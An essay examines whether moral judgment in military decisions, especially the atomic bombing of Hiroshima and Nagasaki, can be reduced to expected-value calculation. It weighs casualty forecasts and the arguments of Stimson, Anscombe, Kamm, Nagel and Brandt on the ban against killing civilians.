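# Can moral judgment in high-stakes military decisions be reduced to a calculation?

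## What would it take to turn a military moral judgment into a calculation?

Political leaders and commanders often defend a decision to kill people by arguing that more would die otherwise. The best-known example is the defence of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Nuclear deterrence rests on a similar comparison, between the danger a threat creates and the war it prevents. The law of war contains a weaker form of this comparison, the proportionality rule, which forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Armed forces now also use software that recommends targets, and its designers have to decide, openly or not, how much weight to give each consideration.

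Philosophers have long disagreed about whether sums like these can settle a moral question. Their disagreement turns on a few terms.

### Results and prohibitions

Outcome-based reasoning judges an act only by how good or bad its results are compared with those of the alternatives. Its most famous version is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who counted only pleasure and pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consequentialism* describes some versions that also value knowledge, freedom or fairness, and some that treat the violation of a right as itself a bad result. Outcome-based reasoning about a military decision can therefore consider more than the number of deaths.

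The technical name for this reasoning, consequentialism, came out of a dispute about the atomic bomb. In her pamphlet *Mr. Truman's Degree* (1956), Elizabeth Anscombe protested against Oxford University's plan to honour Harry Truman, who had ordered the bombing. Two years later she coined the word for the thinking that, in her view, lay behind both Truman's order and the dons' defence of it. As Cremaschi recounts in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, she meant the view that good enough results could justify any kind of act. Philosophers now mostly use the word for the more definite theory that the right act is the one with the best results.

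The opposing idea is the constraint, a moral prohibition that holds even when breaking it would give better results. A constraint on killing civilians differs from the goal of having fewer civilians killed. On the familiar accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Deontological Ethics* (2007), a person may not commit the forbidden act even to stop other people from committing several acts of the same kind. Some who believe in constraints think they are absolute. Others, as McNaughton and Rawling note in *Deontological ethics* (2011), allow breaking a constraint when that is the only way to avoid a catastrophe. A constraint's threshold is the amount of averted harm at which breaking it becomes permissible.

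A ban on every act that kills civilians would rule out almost all modern wars, and most defenders of the constraint do not ask for one. They separate intended harm, which someone chooses as an end or as a means, from foreseen harm, which someone expects as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard example of two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's will, and the other bombs a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Both cause the same number of deaths with the same certainty, but the doctrine condemns the first and permits the second. Anscombe drew the same line. She held that choosing to kill the innocent as a means was always murder, but that a careful attack on munitions factories and dockyards was not, even if the attacker could be sure it would kill some innocent people.

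This doctrine permits foreseen deaths only if the good the attacker aims at is large enough to outweigh them and the attacker has looked for a less harmful way to achieve it. The political theorist Michael Walzer added that soldiers must accept some extra risk to themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to keep such deaths down. So even people who reject purely outcome-based reasoning have to weigh some outcomes against each other.

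### A strike with two options

A calculation needs a set of options, a probability for each possible result of each option, a single scale for valuing every good and harm, and a rule for choosing an option.

In an invented case, enemy rocket launchers stand beside an apartment block. At dawn they will fire on a town and kill 20 civilians unless a commander destroys them first. A strike tonight has a 0.9 chance of destroying the launchers, but it will kill 6 residents of the block whether or not it succeeds. The commander can instead wait for the launchers to drive out to open ground, where a strike would endanger no civilians but has only a 0.7 chance of hitting them before they fire.

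With the probabilities set, the calculation still needs values. Suppose each civilian death counts as −1, and the commander assigns +5 to the military value of destroying the launchers, beyond the lives it saves at dawn. The +5 is a weight, a number that sets how much one consideration counts against another in a total score. It also implies an exchange rate between two unlike goods, since destroying one battery of launchers offsets five civilian deaths.

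The usual way to combine these numbers is expected value: multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. For an act *A*,

$$EV(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,V(o)$$

where *o* runs over the possible results, *P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) is the probability of a result if the commander chooses *A*, and *V*(*o*) is its value.

| Option | Possible result | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
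|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike tonight | Launchers gone, 6 civilians dead | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| | Launchers survive, 26 civilians dead | 0.1 | −26 | −2.6 |
| | **Expected value** | | | **−3.5** |
| Wait | Launchers gone, no civilians dead | 0.7 | +5 | +3.5 |
| | Launchers survive, 20 civilians dead | 0.3 | −20 | −6.0 |
| | **Expected value** | | | **−2.5** |

The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected value, so the commander should wait. (The crew of the launchers appear nowhere in the table. Whoever drew it up had already decided that their deaths count for nothing.)

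That answer depends on the commander's values as well as the facts. If the commander values the launchers at 20 instead of 5, striking tonight scores 10 and waiting scores 8, so the advice reverses, although nothing about the launchers, the residents or the town is different. The tipping point is a value of 10. The four results stand in the same order, from best to worst, at either value, so a commander who can only rank them cannot do the calculation. The commander must also say how much worse one result is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry without an umbrella is best, staying dry with one is second, and getting wet is worst. If these results score 10, 5 and 0, the walker should take the umbrella, but if they score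 8, 4 and 2, the walker should leave it at home.

There may be no correct distance between some goods. According to the same entry, the question of whether an ascetic monk's life contains more or less good than a happy libertine's probably has no good answer. Anyone who assigns a number to each life has nonetheless answered it. Some consequentialists accept that certain values cannot be compared, and that some dilemmas therefore have no solution.

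Using a single scale also means adding up losses and gains that fall on different people. The American political philosophers Robert Nozick and John Rawls both objected to this. A patient may sensibly accept pain now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. The six residents get nothing from their deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* argues that both men dismissed the utilitarian view too easily, because a utilitarian can reply that reducing harm is reasonable from the start, whoever suffers it, and that the patient's choice is just the case in which only one person is affected. That reply is coherent, but it assumes what Nozick and Rawls denied, that a loss to one person and a gain to another belong in one sum.

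The probabilities are less precise than they look, and a small change in one can reverse the decision. If the chance of hitting the launchers in the open is 0.65 and not 0.70, waiting scores −3.75 and the commander should strike tonight, even with the launchers worth only 5. Few intelligence officers could justify choosing one of those figures over the other. Decision theorists also disagree about whether a probability measures a person's degree of confidence, the confidence that the evidence warrants, or an objective chance, and a strike that happens once can't be repeated to check the figure. The outcome won't settle whether the commander chose correctly, either. If the commander waits and the launchers get away and kill 20 people, the decision was wrong by its actual results but may still have been right by its expected ones. Consequentialists disagree about which of the two makes an act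 right, but a commander who has to choose tonight can use only the expected results.

The result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose a junior officer suggests telephoning the residents first. Some of the crew will notice and start to leave, so the chance of destroying the launchers drops to 0.8, but only one resident dies. This option scores −1 and beats both of the others. It was available all along, but scoring the first two options more carefully would not have revealed it. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired US Army major who has taught the service's planning process, describes staffs used to producing one course of action to order "with two throwaways". Comparing a course of action with throwaways is still a real calculation, but it has very little value.

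Someone also has to choose the decision rule. With the launchers worth 20, striking tonight has the higher expected value, but its worst result is 26 dead, compared with 20 for waiting, so a commander whose rule is to avoid the worst case would wait. Military staffs often use a simpler rule than either of these. In the method taught in Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison*, officers rank the courses of action on each criterion and add up the ranks, and the lowest total wins. Ranks don't show how far apart the options are, so an option that comes second by one death gets the same 2 as one that comes second by a thousand. The commander picks the criteria beforehand, and in the university's companion lesson, *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, they are tempo, risk, logistics, political considerations, the enemy's centres of gravity and friendly casualties. Civilian casualties are not on that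 list, though they might be counted under political considerations.

The choice of weights can decide the result in these staff tables, as it does in the invented strike. Army Chemical Review (2016), a US Army professional bulletin, printed an example in which two courses of action tie at three points each and the lower total wins. If the criterion on which the first does better is given double weight, the first wins by four points to five. Doubling the other criterion's weight instead gives the second the win by the same margin. The bulletin tells commanders not to rely on the result alone, because the inputs are largely subjective.

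Now suppose the residents are the crew's families, and the commander bombs the block so that the crew will abandon the launchers in grief and panic. The probability is again 0.9 and six people again die, so the table is identical, and with the launchers worth 20 it favors the attack. Anyone who accepts the constraint on deliberately killing civilians will see this as a different act from the previous one, but the table has no column for whether the killing is deliberate.

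### What "defensible" means

The term "defensible" is more useful when it means that the decider can state the reasons for a decision, other people can check those reasons, and the decider can present them to people who do not share the decider's interests. People sometimes use it to mean only that a lawyer could defend the decision.

The strike table's main strength is that it gives colleagues something specific to dispute. They can challenge a commander who values a target at 5, but not one who only reports a feeling that the target was worth it. Only some of the table's numbers can be checked against outcomes. Over many strikes, an analyst can compare forecast civilian deaths with actual deaths, but no record of past strikes will show whether the launchers were worth 5 or 20.

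The last part is what the commander could say to the residents. This draws partly on Rawls, who held that the right principles for a society are those that people with separate aims would all agree to under fair conditions. The standard here is lower because the residents need not agree. They are owed only a reason that does not depend on their wanting the commander's side to win. Anscombe used a similar test for punishment. The state was acting unjustly if a convict could ask "Why have you done this to me?" and truthfully add that he had not deserved it. Her test does not fully apply here, since she was not writing about air strikes in that passage and bystanders in war never deserve what happens to them. But the residents can ask the same question, and "because the launchers were worth 20" is a weak answer unless the commander can explain how that value was chosen.

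A decision can be defensible even if it turns out to be mistaken. Someone who guesses right or keeps their reasons secret can also make a correct decision that is indefensible.

### Three separate claims

Arguments about moral arithmetic in war often slide between three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that a formula can represent moral judgments. This may well be true, but it may not matter much. Several philosophers have argued that any plausible moral theory can be rewritten as a version of consequentialism, given enough freedom in deciding what counts as a bad result. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* observes that if they are right, the label "consequentialist" is not very informative. Its article *Decision Theory* similarly says that rational people act as if they maximised expected utility (expected value, with utility as the measure of value), even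 if they have never heard of it. A formula might likewise fit every decision a scrupulous commander makes, but it would only describe that commander's judgment and would not help someone who has yet to form one.

A stronger claim is that a formula can guide a decision-maker to the right choice. For that, the numbers must be available beforehand and good enough that people who use them make fewer bad mistakes than people who don't. Many consequentialists doubt this. They think an act is right because of its good results, but they don't propose calculating those results as a way to choose the act, just as a golfer doesn't work out the physics of the ball's flight before each shot. Bentham himself did not expect anyone to use his calculus before every moral judgment. Someone can hold that only results matter and still want commanders to follow a flat rule against bombing apartment blocks, because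 commanders under pressure miscalculate. The British philosopher Bernard Williams went further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bernard Williams*, he denied that any ethical theory, together with some facts, could yield a decision procedure for moral reasoning.

The strongest claim is that following the formula leaves out nothing of moral importance. The crew's families are a problem for this claim, and so is the objection about adding up losses across different people. Another problem is that a commander might use the table, make the best choice available that night, and still owe something to the relatives of the dead. Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for the guilt, regret or duty of repair left after a justified act that wronged someone.

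None of these claims proves the next. A judgment might be expressible as a number that no one could have calculated in time, and a calculation that identifies the best option may still leave out some of the decider's obligations. The following sections test all three claims, beginning with Truman's decision, where the totals are still disputed.

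## Did the numbers justify the atomic bombing of Japan?

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki on 9 August. Japan offered to surrender the next day. The standard defence of the bombing appeared in *Harper's Magazine* in February 1947, under the name of Henry Stimson, who had been secretary of war. James Conant, a senior scientific adviser to the bomb project, had urged him to answer the growing criticism, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Stimson on the Bomb*. According to an account on the history site Bunk, the young McGeorge Bundy wrote most of the text, and Conant and General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, helped edit it. Because people who had built the bomb helped make the case for using it, that case needs checking against the figures officials had in 1945.

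### Stimson's argument

Stimson's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947) starts from a goal, the "prompt and complete surrender of Japan". Stimson thought only the complete destruction of Japan's military power could lead to lasting peace. He argued that Japan's leaders would not surrender without a shock. Japan had about five million men under arms and some 5,000 suicide aircraft. Its leaders had asked Moscow to mediate, but their vague proposals involved keeping important conquered territory, and Washington did not take them seriously.

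Without a shock, the United States would invade. American forces planned to land on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, on 1 November 1945, and on Honshu, where Tokyo is, the following spring. Stimson expected the main fighting to last until at least late 1946. His advisers had told him the invasion might cause over a million casualties among American forces alone, and he expected Japanese losses to be much larger.

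Stimson also had to rule out less deadly ways to use the bomb. The Interim Committee, which he chaired and which advised Truman on atomic policy, considered a detailed warning and a demonstration in an uninhabited place. It rejected both because neither seemed likely to produce a surrender, a dud would have been a disaster, and there were very few bombs. Stimson concluded that bombing the cities would save many times more lives, American and Japanese, than it would take. He put the death toll at over 100,000 Japanese and called the bombing "our least abhorrent choice".

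The same reasoning is still used. In *Götterdämmerung in Japan*, Shermer (2026) argues that the bombings contributed to the surrender, that substantially more people would probably have died without them, and that they were therefore morally justified. The first two claims are not enough to establish the third. Even if only results matter, justifying the bombings requires comparing them with the best available alternative. Comparing them only with an invasion can show only that they were better than an invasion.

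### Deaths and casualties

In military usage, a casualty is anyone killed, wounded or missing. Much of the dispute over the 1945 bombing comes from comparing one person's casualty figures with another's death figures.

The best-documented forecast came from the Joint War Plans Committee, a group of planners under the chiefs of staff. Truman had asked for estimates of losses because he meant to choose the campaign that would lose the fewest American lives. The CIA's *The Final Months of the War With Japan*, by the former intelligence official Douglas MacEachin, reports that on 15 June 1945 the planners produced a table of killed, wounded and missing, which they called an "educated guess". A more senior staff removed the table before the paper went to the chiefs.

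Truman met the chiefs on 18 June. *Minutes of Meeting Held at the White House* (McFarland, 1945) records that General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, read out a paper arguing that it would be wrong to give a numerical estimate of casualties. The paper instead offered loss ratios from earlier battles and suggested that casualties in the first 30 days on Kyushu should not exceed the 31,000 suffered on the Philippine island of Luzon. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, thought Okinawa, where 35% of the troops had become casualties, was a better guide. He asked how many men would go to Kyushu, and Marshall said 766,700. Applying Leahy's percentage to that number gives about 268,000 casualties, but nobody in the minutes does this calculation.

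Some forecasts were much higher. In May the former president Herbert Hoover sent Truman a memo warning of 500,000 to a million American deaths. The historian Barton Bernstein has maintained that there is no proof Truman ever saw it, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima Revisited* reports that, according to the military historian D. M. Giangreco, documents show Truman read the memo and ordered advisers to respond to it. The physicist William Shockley gave figures nearly as high in a letter of 21 July that JF Ptak Science Books (2009) reproduces. He was proposing a study of casualties in past wars, and his figures depended on the study reaching a particular result.

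| Source of the figure | What it covers | American deaths | American casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoover, May 1945 | Invasion of Japan | 500,000 to 1 million | 2 to 5 million (implied) |
| Planners, 15 June 1945 | Kyushu, after which Japan surrenders | 25,000 | 132,500 |
| Planners, 15 June 1945 | Southern Kyushu and the Tokyo Plain | 40,000 | 193,500 |
| Planners, 15 June 1945 | Kyushu and the Tokyo Plain | 46,000 | 220,000 |
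| General MacArthur's staff, June 1945 | Southern Kyushu, first 90 days | not given | 105,050 |
| Shockley, 21 July 1945 | Defeat of Japan | 400,000 to 800,000 | 1.7 to 4 million |
| Stimson, 1947 | Whole invasion plan | not given | over 1 million |
| Truman's letter, 1953 | Invasion as far as the Tokyo Plain | not given | 250,000 to 1 million |
| Truman, 1955 | Invasion of Japan | 500,000 | not given |

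Truman's first draft of his letter said Marshall had told him to expect at least a quarter of a million casualties. His staff added "as much as a million" to avoid appearing to contradict Stimson's article. Mises Wire, a libertarian institute's site, estimates that at the usual Pacific ratio of deaths to casualties, the letter's range implies between 50,000 and 250,000 deaths, well short of the 500,000 that Truman claimed two years later. Bernstein calls the half-million figure a postwar creation. A reader's letter in the Los Angeles Times, *Myth of Lives Saved by A-Bombs*, summarizes Bernstein's own estimate as 40,000 to 50,000 American lives saved, and perhaps only 20,000.

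Bernstein is right that the military planners forecast far fewer than half a million deaths, but people in Washington had written down numbers of that size before the bombing. The planners' forecast was also out of date by August. They had assumed 350,000 Japanese troops on Kyushu, but by 2 August American codebreakers had identified 534,000, and Japanese documents showed after the war that there had been 900,000. Nobody is known to have revised the forecast, and an honest revision would surely have raised it.

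The build-up helps Stimson's case less than it seems to, because the bloodier an invasion looked, the less likely it was to go ahead if the bomb wasn't used. The planners were so alarmed that on 4 August they recommended studying other landing sites, and the chiefs of staff were about to consider the question when the bomb fell. MacEachin thinks the navy and air commanders would then have argued again for blockade and bombing without an invasion.

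### Doing the sum

The bombs' death toll is also uncertain. E-International Relations' *Strategic or Symbolic* gives a range of 130,000 to 230,000 for the two cities. The Japan Times reports Hiroshima's own estimate of about 140,000 dead by the end of 1945, but History Hit's *How Many People Died in the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Bombings?* cites other surveys that put the city's toll at around 90,000. Nobody knows exactly how many people were in Hiroshima that morning, and the blast left no trace of many of them. The lowest estimates for Nagasaki are around 39,000. Lindsay (2026), in *The Bombing of Nagasaki*, gives 140,000 for Hiroshima and 74,000 for Nagasaki, or 214,000 together.

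Any alternative to the bombing has a death toll of its own, which a simple formula can represent:

$$D = G + (r + m)\,t$$

*G* is the number of people who die in ground fighting for Japan, *r* the number who die each month in Japan from air raids and hunger, *m* the number who die each month elsewhere in Asia, and *t* the number of extra months of war.

None of these is known. For *G*, the table below takes the American forecasts and adds two Japanese dead for every American casualty, the ratio at Okinawa in the figures Marshall showed Truman. It assumes that *r* is 50,000 and that *m* is either zero or 200,000. The 200,000 is the lowest number that fits the British journalist Oliver Kamm's claim, in *Hiroshima and ethics*, that the peoples under Japanese rule were dying "in their hundreds of thousands each month". He cites no source. Bold marks the totals below 214,000, where the alternative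 would have killed fewer people than the bombing.

| Alternative | Extra months | Deaths in ground fighting | Total deaths, ignoring the rest of Asia | Total deaths, with 200,000 a month in the rest of Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invade Kyushu, planners' forecast | 6 | 290,000 | 590,000 | 1.8 million |
| Invade Kyushu and the Tokyo Plain, planners' forecast | 15 | 490,000 | 1.2 million | 4.2 million |
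| The same invasion with Stimson's million casualties | 15 | 2.2 million | 3.0 million | 6.0 million |
| Blockade and air raids | 6 | 0 | 300,000 | 1.5 million |
| Wait for Soviet entry, which brings surrender | 1 | 0 | **50,000** | 250,000 |
| Demonstration that works | 0.5 | 0 | **25,000** | **125,000** |
| Demonstration that fails, after which the cities are bombed | 0.5 | 0 | 239,000 | 339,000 |
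| Changed surrender terms, accepted at once | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** |

The famous dispute over invasion forecasts matters only if American deaths alone are weighed against deaths in the two cities. On that comparison, the bombing was unjustified if the planners' forecast of 46,000 American deaths was right, and justified if Truman's 500,000 was. Under Stimson's forecast of a million casualties, of whom about 210,000 would have died, the two tolls are almost equal. When the Japanese deaths in an invasion are counted too, the bombing comes out better on every forecast. Critics who cite only the 46,000 leave out the Japanese conscripts who would have died on the beaches. Every verdict in the table is the same whether the bombs killed 130,000 people or 230,000.

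Deaths in the rest of Asia affect the result much more. If Kamm's figure is right, more people die in one month of waiting for the Soviet Union than from both bombs. The break-even point is 164,000 deaths a month, so this row depends on a number that Stimson did not mention and Kamm does not document. The row also leaves out the extra fighting in Manchuria. The blockade row also depends on an assumed number, 50,000 deaths a month in Japan. If the actual number is below about 36,000, and deaths in the rest of Asia are ignored, blockade kills fewer people than the bombing.

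Many of those 50,000 people would have died in American fire raids. Metropolis Japan's *Why Did America Choose to Bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (2026) objects that defenders of the bomb count as lives saved people whom the United States would otherwise have killed itself. Stimson does list the end of the fire raids among the benefits. The bomb may well have been a lesser evil than six months of raids, but Stimson's own department could also have stopped the raids. People who treat their own future conduct as fixed can justify almost anything less harmful than that conduct.

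### The chance that another option would work

Most rows in the table assume that the alternative succeeds, which nobody could have known. Suppose the United States tries something else first and bombs the cities only if that fails. If the attempt has a probability *p* of working and delays the end of the war by *d* months, it saves lives on average when

$$p \times 214{,}000 > (r + m)\,d$$

A demonstration that causes a two-week delay therefore needs a 12% chance of success if deaths in the rest of Asia are left out, and a 58% chance if they are counted at 200,000 a month. Kamm thinks it had no chance. Even after both cities were bombed, Japan's leaders could not agree whether to surrender, and the emperor had to break the deadlock.

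Changing the surrender terms is different because it needed no delay. On 2 July Stimson himself advised Truman to tell Japan that it might keep a constitutional monarchy under its present dynasty, and wrote that this would substantially improve the chances of acceptance. The Potsdam Declaration, the ultimatum the Allies issued on 26 July, followed his memo closely but did not mention the emperor. With no delay (*d* = 0), even a small chance of success makes the offer worth including, unless the offer itself would have prolonged the war.

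Offering to let Japan keep its emperor might have encouraged its military leaders to hold out. They were counting on fear of casualties to make the Allies soften their terms, and they could have read a concession as proof that this strategy was working. They also wanted far more than the emperor. MacEachin notes that even after the bombing they insisted on no occupation, and on disarming their own forces and trying their own war criminals. The offer may therefore have had little chance of working. That is a reason to give it a low probability, but Stimson's claim that the bomb was the "least abhorrent choice" requires a reason to exclude the offer altogether.

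Historians still disagree about the facts that would settle this question. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, lists among the open questions how far the bombs influenced the surrender, whether Nagasaki was necessary, and whether the Soviet declaration of war would have been enough. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August, between the two bombings, so the effects of the bombs and the declaration are very hard to separate. Shermer quotes Japan's navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, who called the bombs and the Soviet entry together "gifts from the gods". The remark supports the claim that the bombs contributed, but it doesn't show whether Soviet entry alone would have been enough. When Lindsay surveyed historians of American foreign policy, they ranked Nagasaki as a worse decision than Hiroshima.

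### Who drew up the list

Truman may never have been asked to choose between the bomb and an invasion. *Four Days in May* (Malloy, 2009) finds no evidence that any senior American official considered whether to use the bomb. They argued about where, when and how to use it.

Malloy shows how officials raised the question of surrender terms and then dropped it. On 28 May Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Tokyo, asked Truman to promise publicly that Japan could keep its emperor. Truman sounded sympathetic and told him to consult the military chiefs. They met in Stimson's office the next day. Stimson agreed with the idea but thought the timing was wrong, and the meeting ended without a decision. Stimson wrote in his diary that the meeting had been awkward because some of those present were not allowed to know about the bomb, which he thought would govern the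 whole situation. Three days later the Interim Committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible. Malloy thinks Stimson meant to return to the terms once the bomb was ready and did not foresee how hard that would be after the decisions about its use.

The option that the May meeting postponed is the only one in the table that could have reduced the total to zero. It was dropped because of who had clearance to hear a secret and how officials had divided up the agenda, and more careful casualty forecasts would not have changed that.

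### Killing as a means

In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, Anscombe agrees that, given the conditions, the bombs probably saved a huge number of lives, since the Allies would otherwise have invaded. Her first objection is that the bombing was still murder, because it killed innocent people as a means to an end.

She uses "innocent" to mean "not harming." An enemy may attack a conscript, even a blameless one, because he is fighting. But a farmer whose wheat might feed the troops neither fights nor supplies weapons, so an enemy may not target him. Both cities had military importance, as Stimson insists. Hiroshima held an army headquarters, and Nagasaki was a port with war factories. A defender of the bombings could try to argue that the civilians there died as a side effect of attacks on those military sites.

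The planning records make that hard to believe. The Interim Committee wanted a war plant surrounded by the houses and other buildings "most susceptible to damage", and no prior warning. The officers and scientists who chose the targets looked for urban areas at least three miles across and rejected an isolated military site, partly because they feared missing it. Stimson calls the bomb a "psychological weapon" and quotes the physicist Karl Compton, who thought that Japan surrendered because it had experienced what such a bomb does to a community. The plan depended on harming the people of the city, much like the invented attack on the rocket crew's families.

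Anscombe anticipates a more careful defense, that the plan needed a visibly ruined city but not the deaths. She writes that if an attacker can reach a target only by attacking something that includes large numbers of innocent people, the attacker can't very well say that they died by accident. That seems right for a bomb aimed at a city, though it leaves open how many is a large number.

Kamm replies that intentionally killing innocent people is usually, but not always, wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which saboteurs sank a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water that Germany needed for an atomic bomb, and 26 people died. Bertram (2007), in *Kamm versus Anscombe*, answers that Kamm has dropped the words "as a means to their ends" from Anscombe's principle. The saboteurs wanted to sink the heavy water, and the passengers' deaths did not help them do it. At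 Hiroshima, Bertram writes, the Americans killed one group of people to persuade a different group to make a political decision.

Bertram is more convincing in this exchange, because the ferry case involves foreseen harm and cannot show that intended harm is sometimes right. Kamm's argument about the occupied peoples of Asia is stronger. He applies to them Michael Walzer's idea of a supreme emergency, in which a great enough danger can override the ban on killing civilians. With that argument, Kamm can accept everything Anscombe says about means and still hold that her constraint has a threshold.

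### The goal behind the sum

Her second objection is about the words "given the conditions". The Allies needed either an invasion or a bomb only because they would accept nothing short of unconditional surrender, and she calls their insistence on it "the root of all evil". Oxford University Press' *G.E.M. Anscombe on the evil of demanding unconditional surrender in war* traces the idea to an essay she wrote as a student. She argued there that a just war aims to right specific wrongs, and that the side fighting it must make peace once those wrongs have been righted. An unlimited demand invites the enemy to resist without limit, and the side that made the demand can then cite that resistance as its reason for killing more people.

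Unlike the first objection, this one depends on history, and Kamm makes some good points about it. Anscombe writes that Japan had made two attempts at a negotiated peace. Kamm denies that its government made any, and says that some members of the elite had merely imagined a bargain in which Japan kept its autocracy and its empire. Stimson's description of the approaches to Moscow is consistent with Kamm's account. Kamm also rejects Anscombe's complaint that the Potsdam terms were vague, and on most points they were clear enough. But they left out the emperor's future, which Grew considered the greatest obstacle to surrender. In August, after the bombs, the Allies replied to Japan's surrender offer with wording that implicitly recognised the emperor's position.

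Kamm regards unconditional surrender as a just and necessary demand. If he is right, the benefits of the bombing included an occupied and disarmed Japan as well as the lives saved. An outcome-based defence then has to count that benefit and state how many deaths it was worth, since softer terms might have saved lives without achieving this. Neither Stimson nor Kamm gives a figure. Stimson took complete surrender as given and looked for the way to get it with the least loss of life, so he had ruled out any lesser outcome before he started counting.

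At the White House meeting of 18 June, only Leahy is on record as asking whether unconditional surrender was worth the casualties. He saw no threat from Japan in the foreseeable future even without it, and he feared that insisting on it would only make the Japanese desperate and increase American casualties. Truman replied that he had left Congress free to act, but that he did not feel he could do anything then to change public opinion.

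## Can a ban on killing civilians give way when enough lives are at stake?

Oliver Kamm agrees that deliberately killing civilians is usually wrong but defends the atomic bombing as an exception. Anscombe allowed no exceptions and counted killing the innocent among the things forbidden "whatever consequences threaten" (quoted in Cremaschi). Philosophers between these two positions disagree about what could lift the ban: better long-term results, a threat to a nation's existence, or simply a large enough number of lives at stake.

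### A ban with no exceptions

During the Vietnam War, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel defended the absolute ban in *War and Massacre* (1972). He contrasted utilitarianism, which gives priority to what will happen, with absolutism, which gives priority to what one is doing. An absolutist can still pursue the best results, but only by means the ban allows.

The ban forbids deliberately doing certain things to people. It cannot cover every act that leads to an innocent person's death, because a doctor with one dose of medicine and two dying patients would then have no permissible option. As with other constraints, a person may not commit one murder even to prevent several.

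Nagel argues that the wish to keep one's own hands clean can't be the reason for the ban on killing civilians, because murder can only dirty someone's hands if there is already something wrong with it. He is answering the objection that refusing to break the ban when many lives are at stake can look selfish, especially in a president who is responsible for millions of people.

Nagel's own reason is that hostility is a relation between people and should be directed at whoever provoked it and at what they did to provoke it. A passenger arguing with a taxi driver about the fare should not mock the driver's accent or flatten a tyre. A soldier may machine-gun a man who is throwing grenades at him, but he may not distract the man by machine-gunning his wife and children, who are standing nearby, even if that would work just as well. Nagel calls this Hiroshima on a smaller scale, and the invented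 attack on the rocket crew's families is another case.

Nagel also asks what the attacker could say to the victim. "It's either you or me" makes sense to an enemy soldier. The Americans would have to tell a resident of Hiroshima that they were burning him to give his government a reason to surrender. A utilitarian might be willing to say that and expect a reasonable victim to accept it. Nagel replies that this justifies the act to the world at large, but someone who does something terrible to a person may owe that person a justification.

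His test explains why the victims deserve an answer, but it is less clear that the answer has to satisfy them. The people who would die if the attacker held back could also ask why, and they might not be satisfied to hear that saving them would have meant killing someone else.

Even Nagel thinks it may become impossible to keep the ban when doing so is extremely certain to have overwhelmingly bad results. Breaking it would still not be justified, so someone in that position might do wrong whatever they chose. This conflicts with the common principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty they are unable to fulfil. People do get into such traps through their own fault, for example by promising to marry two people. More disturbingly, Nagel suggests that the world, or someone else's actions, could put a blameless person in one. He may be right, but this would not help a president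 decide what to do.

### A military target inside a city

An absolute ban on deliberate killing is only as strict as its definition of "deliberate". Suppose a nuclear weapon would destroy an enemy's army headquarters in the middle of a city and kill 80,000 civilians. Under the doctrine of double effect, the attacker can argue that the civilian deaths are foreseen but not intended.

One way to check this is to ask whether the attack would still achieve its purpose if all the civilians had left the day before. A strike meant to destroy the headquarters would, but bombing an empty Hiroshima would have demonstrated much less forcefully what the bomb does to a community. So the strike on the headquarters passes the part of the doctrine that the bombing of Hiroshima fails.

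Nagel thinks this part is too easy to pass, because the same attack can be accurately described in different ways. He imagines an air attack on a village of 100 people, 20 of whom the attacker believes to be guerrillas. A critic can say that the attacker is killing everyone in the village as a means of killing the guerrillas. The attacker can reply that the means is bombing the area where the guerrillas are, and that the other 80 people die as a side effect.

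Nagel therefore prefers a simpler distinction, between what someone does to people and what merely happens to them as a result. Someone who bombs a village slaughters the civilians in it, but a doctor who gives the only dose to one of two patients does not kill the other. This distinction would rule out the nuclear strike, and it might also rule out the careful attack on a munitions factory that Anscombe allowed, if the bombs kill people who live next door. Nagel admits that the distinction needs clarification.

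The strike is harder to justify under the doctrine's other conditions, which require that the good be large enough and that there be no less harmful way to achieve it. Very few headquarters are worth 80,000 lives, and ordinary bombs might destroy this one. On Walzer's stricter version, the attacker should use them even if more aircrew would die. The doctrine can therefore rule out the strike, but only by weighing outcomes, and an attacker who values the headquarters highly enough will still conclude that the strike is justified.

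A government could also exploit the doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word "avoision" for arranging the means to an end so that morality permits what it would otherwise forbid. A government that wanted to terrify a country could choose to attack a city because it contains a headquarters, then call the headquarters the target. The details of the plan would often reveal the real aim. Someone who only wanted to destroy the headquarters would use the smallest weapon that could do it, and would prefer the building to be far from any civilians.

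### A ban kept for its results

Outcome-based reasoning can also support a firm ban if people use it to choose rules rather than individual acts. On this view, the right rules are the ones that would have the best results if people adopted them, and a commander should follow them even when breaking one seems better. The American philosopher Richard Brandt applied this idea to battlefield nuclear weapons in a talk at the US Military Academy at West Point. *The Proceedings of the War and Morality Symposium* (Rains and McRee, 1980) includes the talk and a reply by Nagel.

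Brandt's main reason was that few commanders can work out expected values in combat, so someone has to write them a book of simple rules. His example was a rule in the Army's manual that prohibited using an atomic weapon if it would cause more than 5% civilian casualties, except in a great emergency. He did not say what the 5% was a percentage of. An officer could apply the rule without moral speculation by using tables of expected deaths at each distance from the explosion. Brandt claimed only that utilitarian reasoning could be used to choose a figure, not that 5% was the right one.

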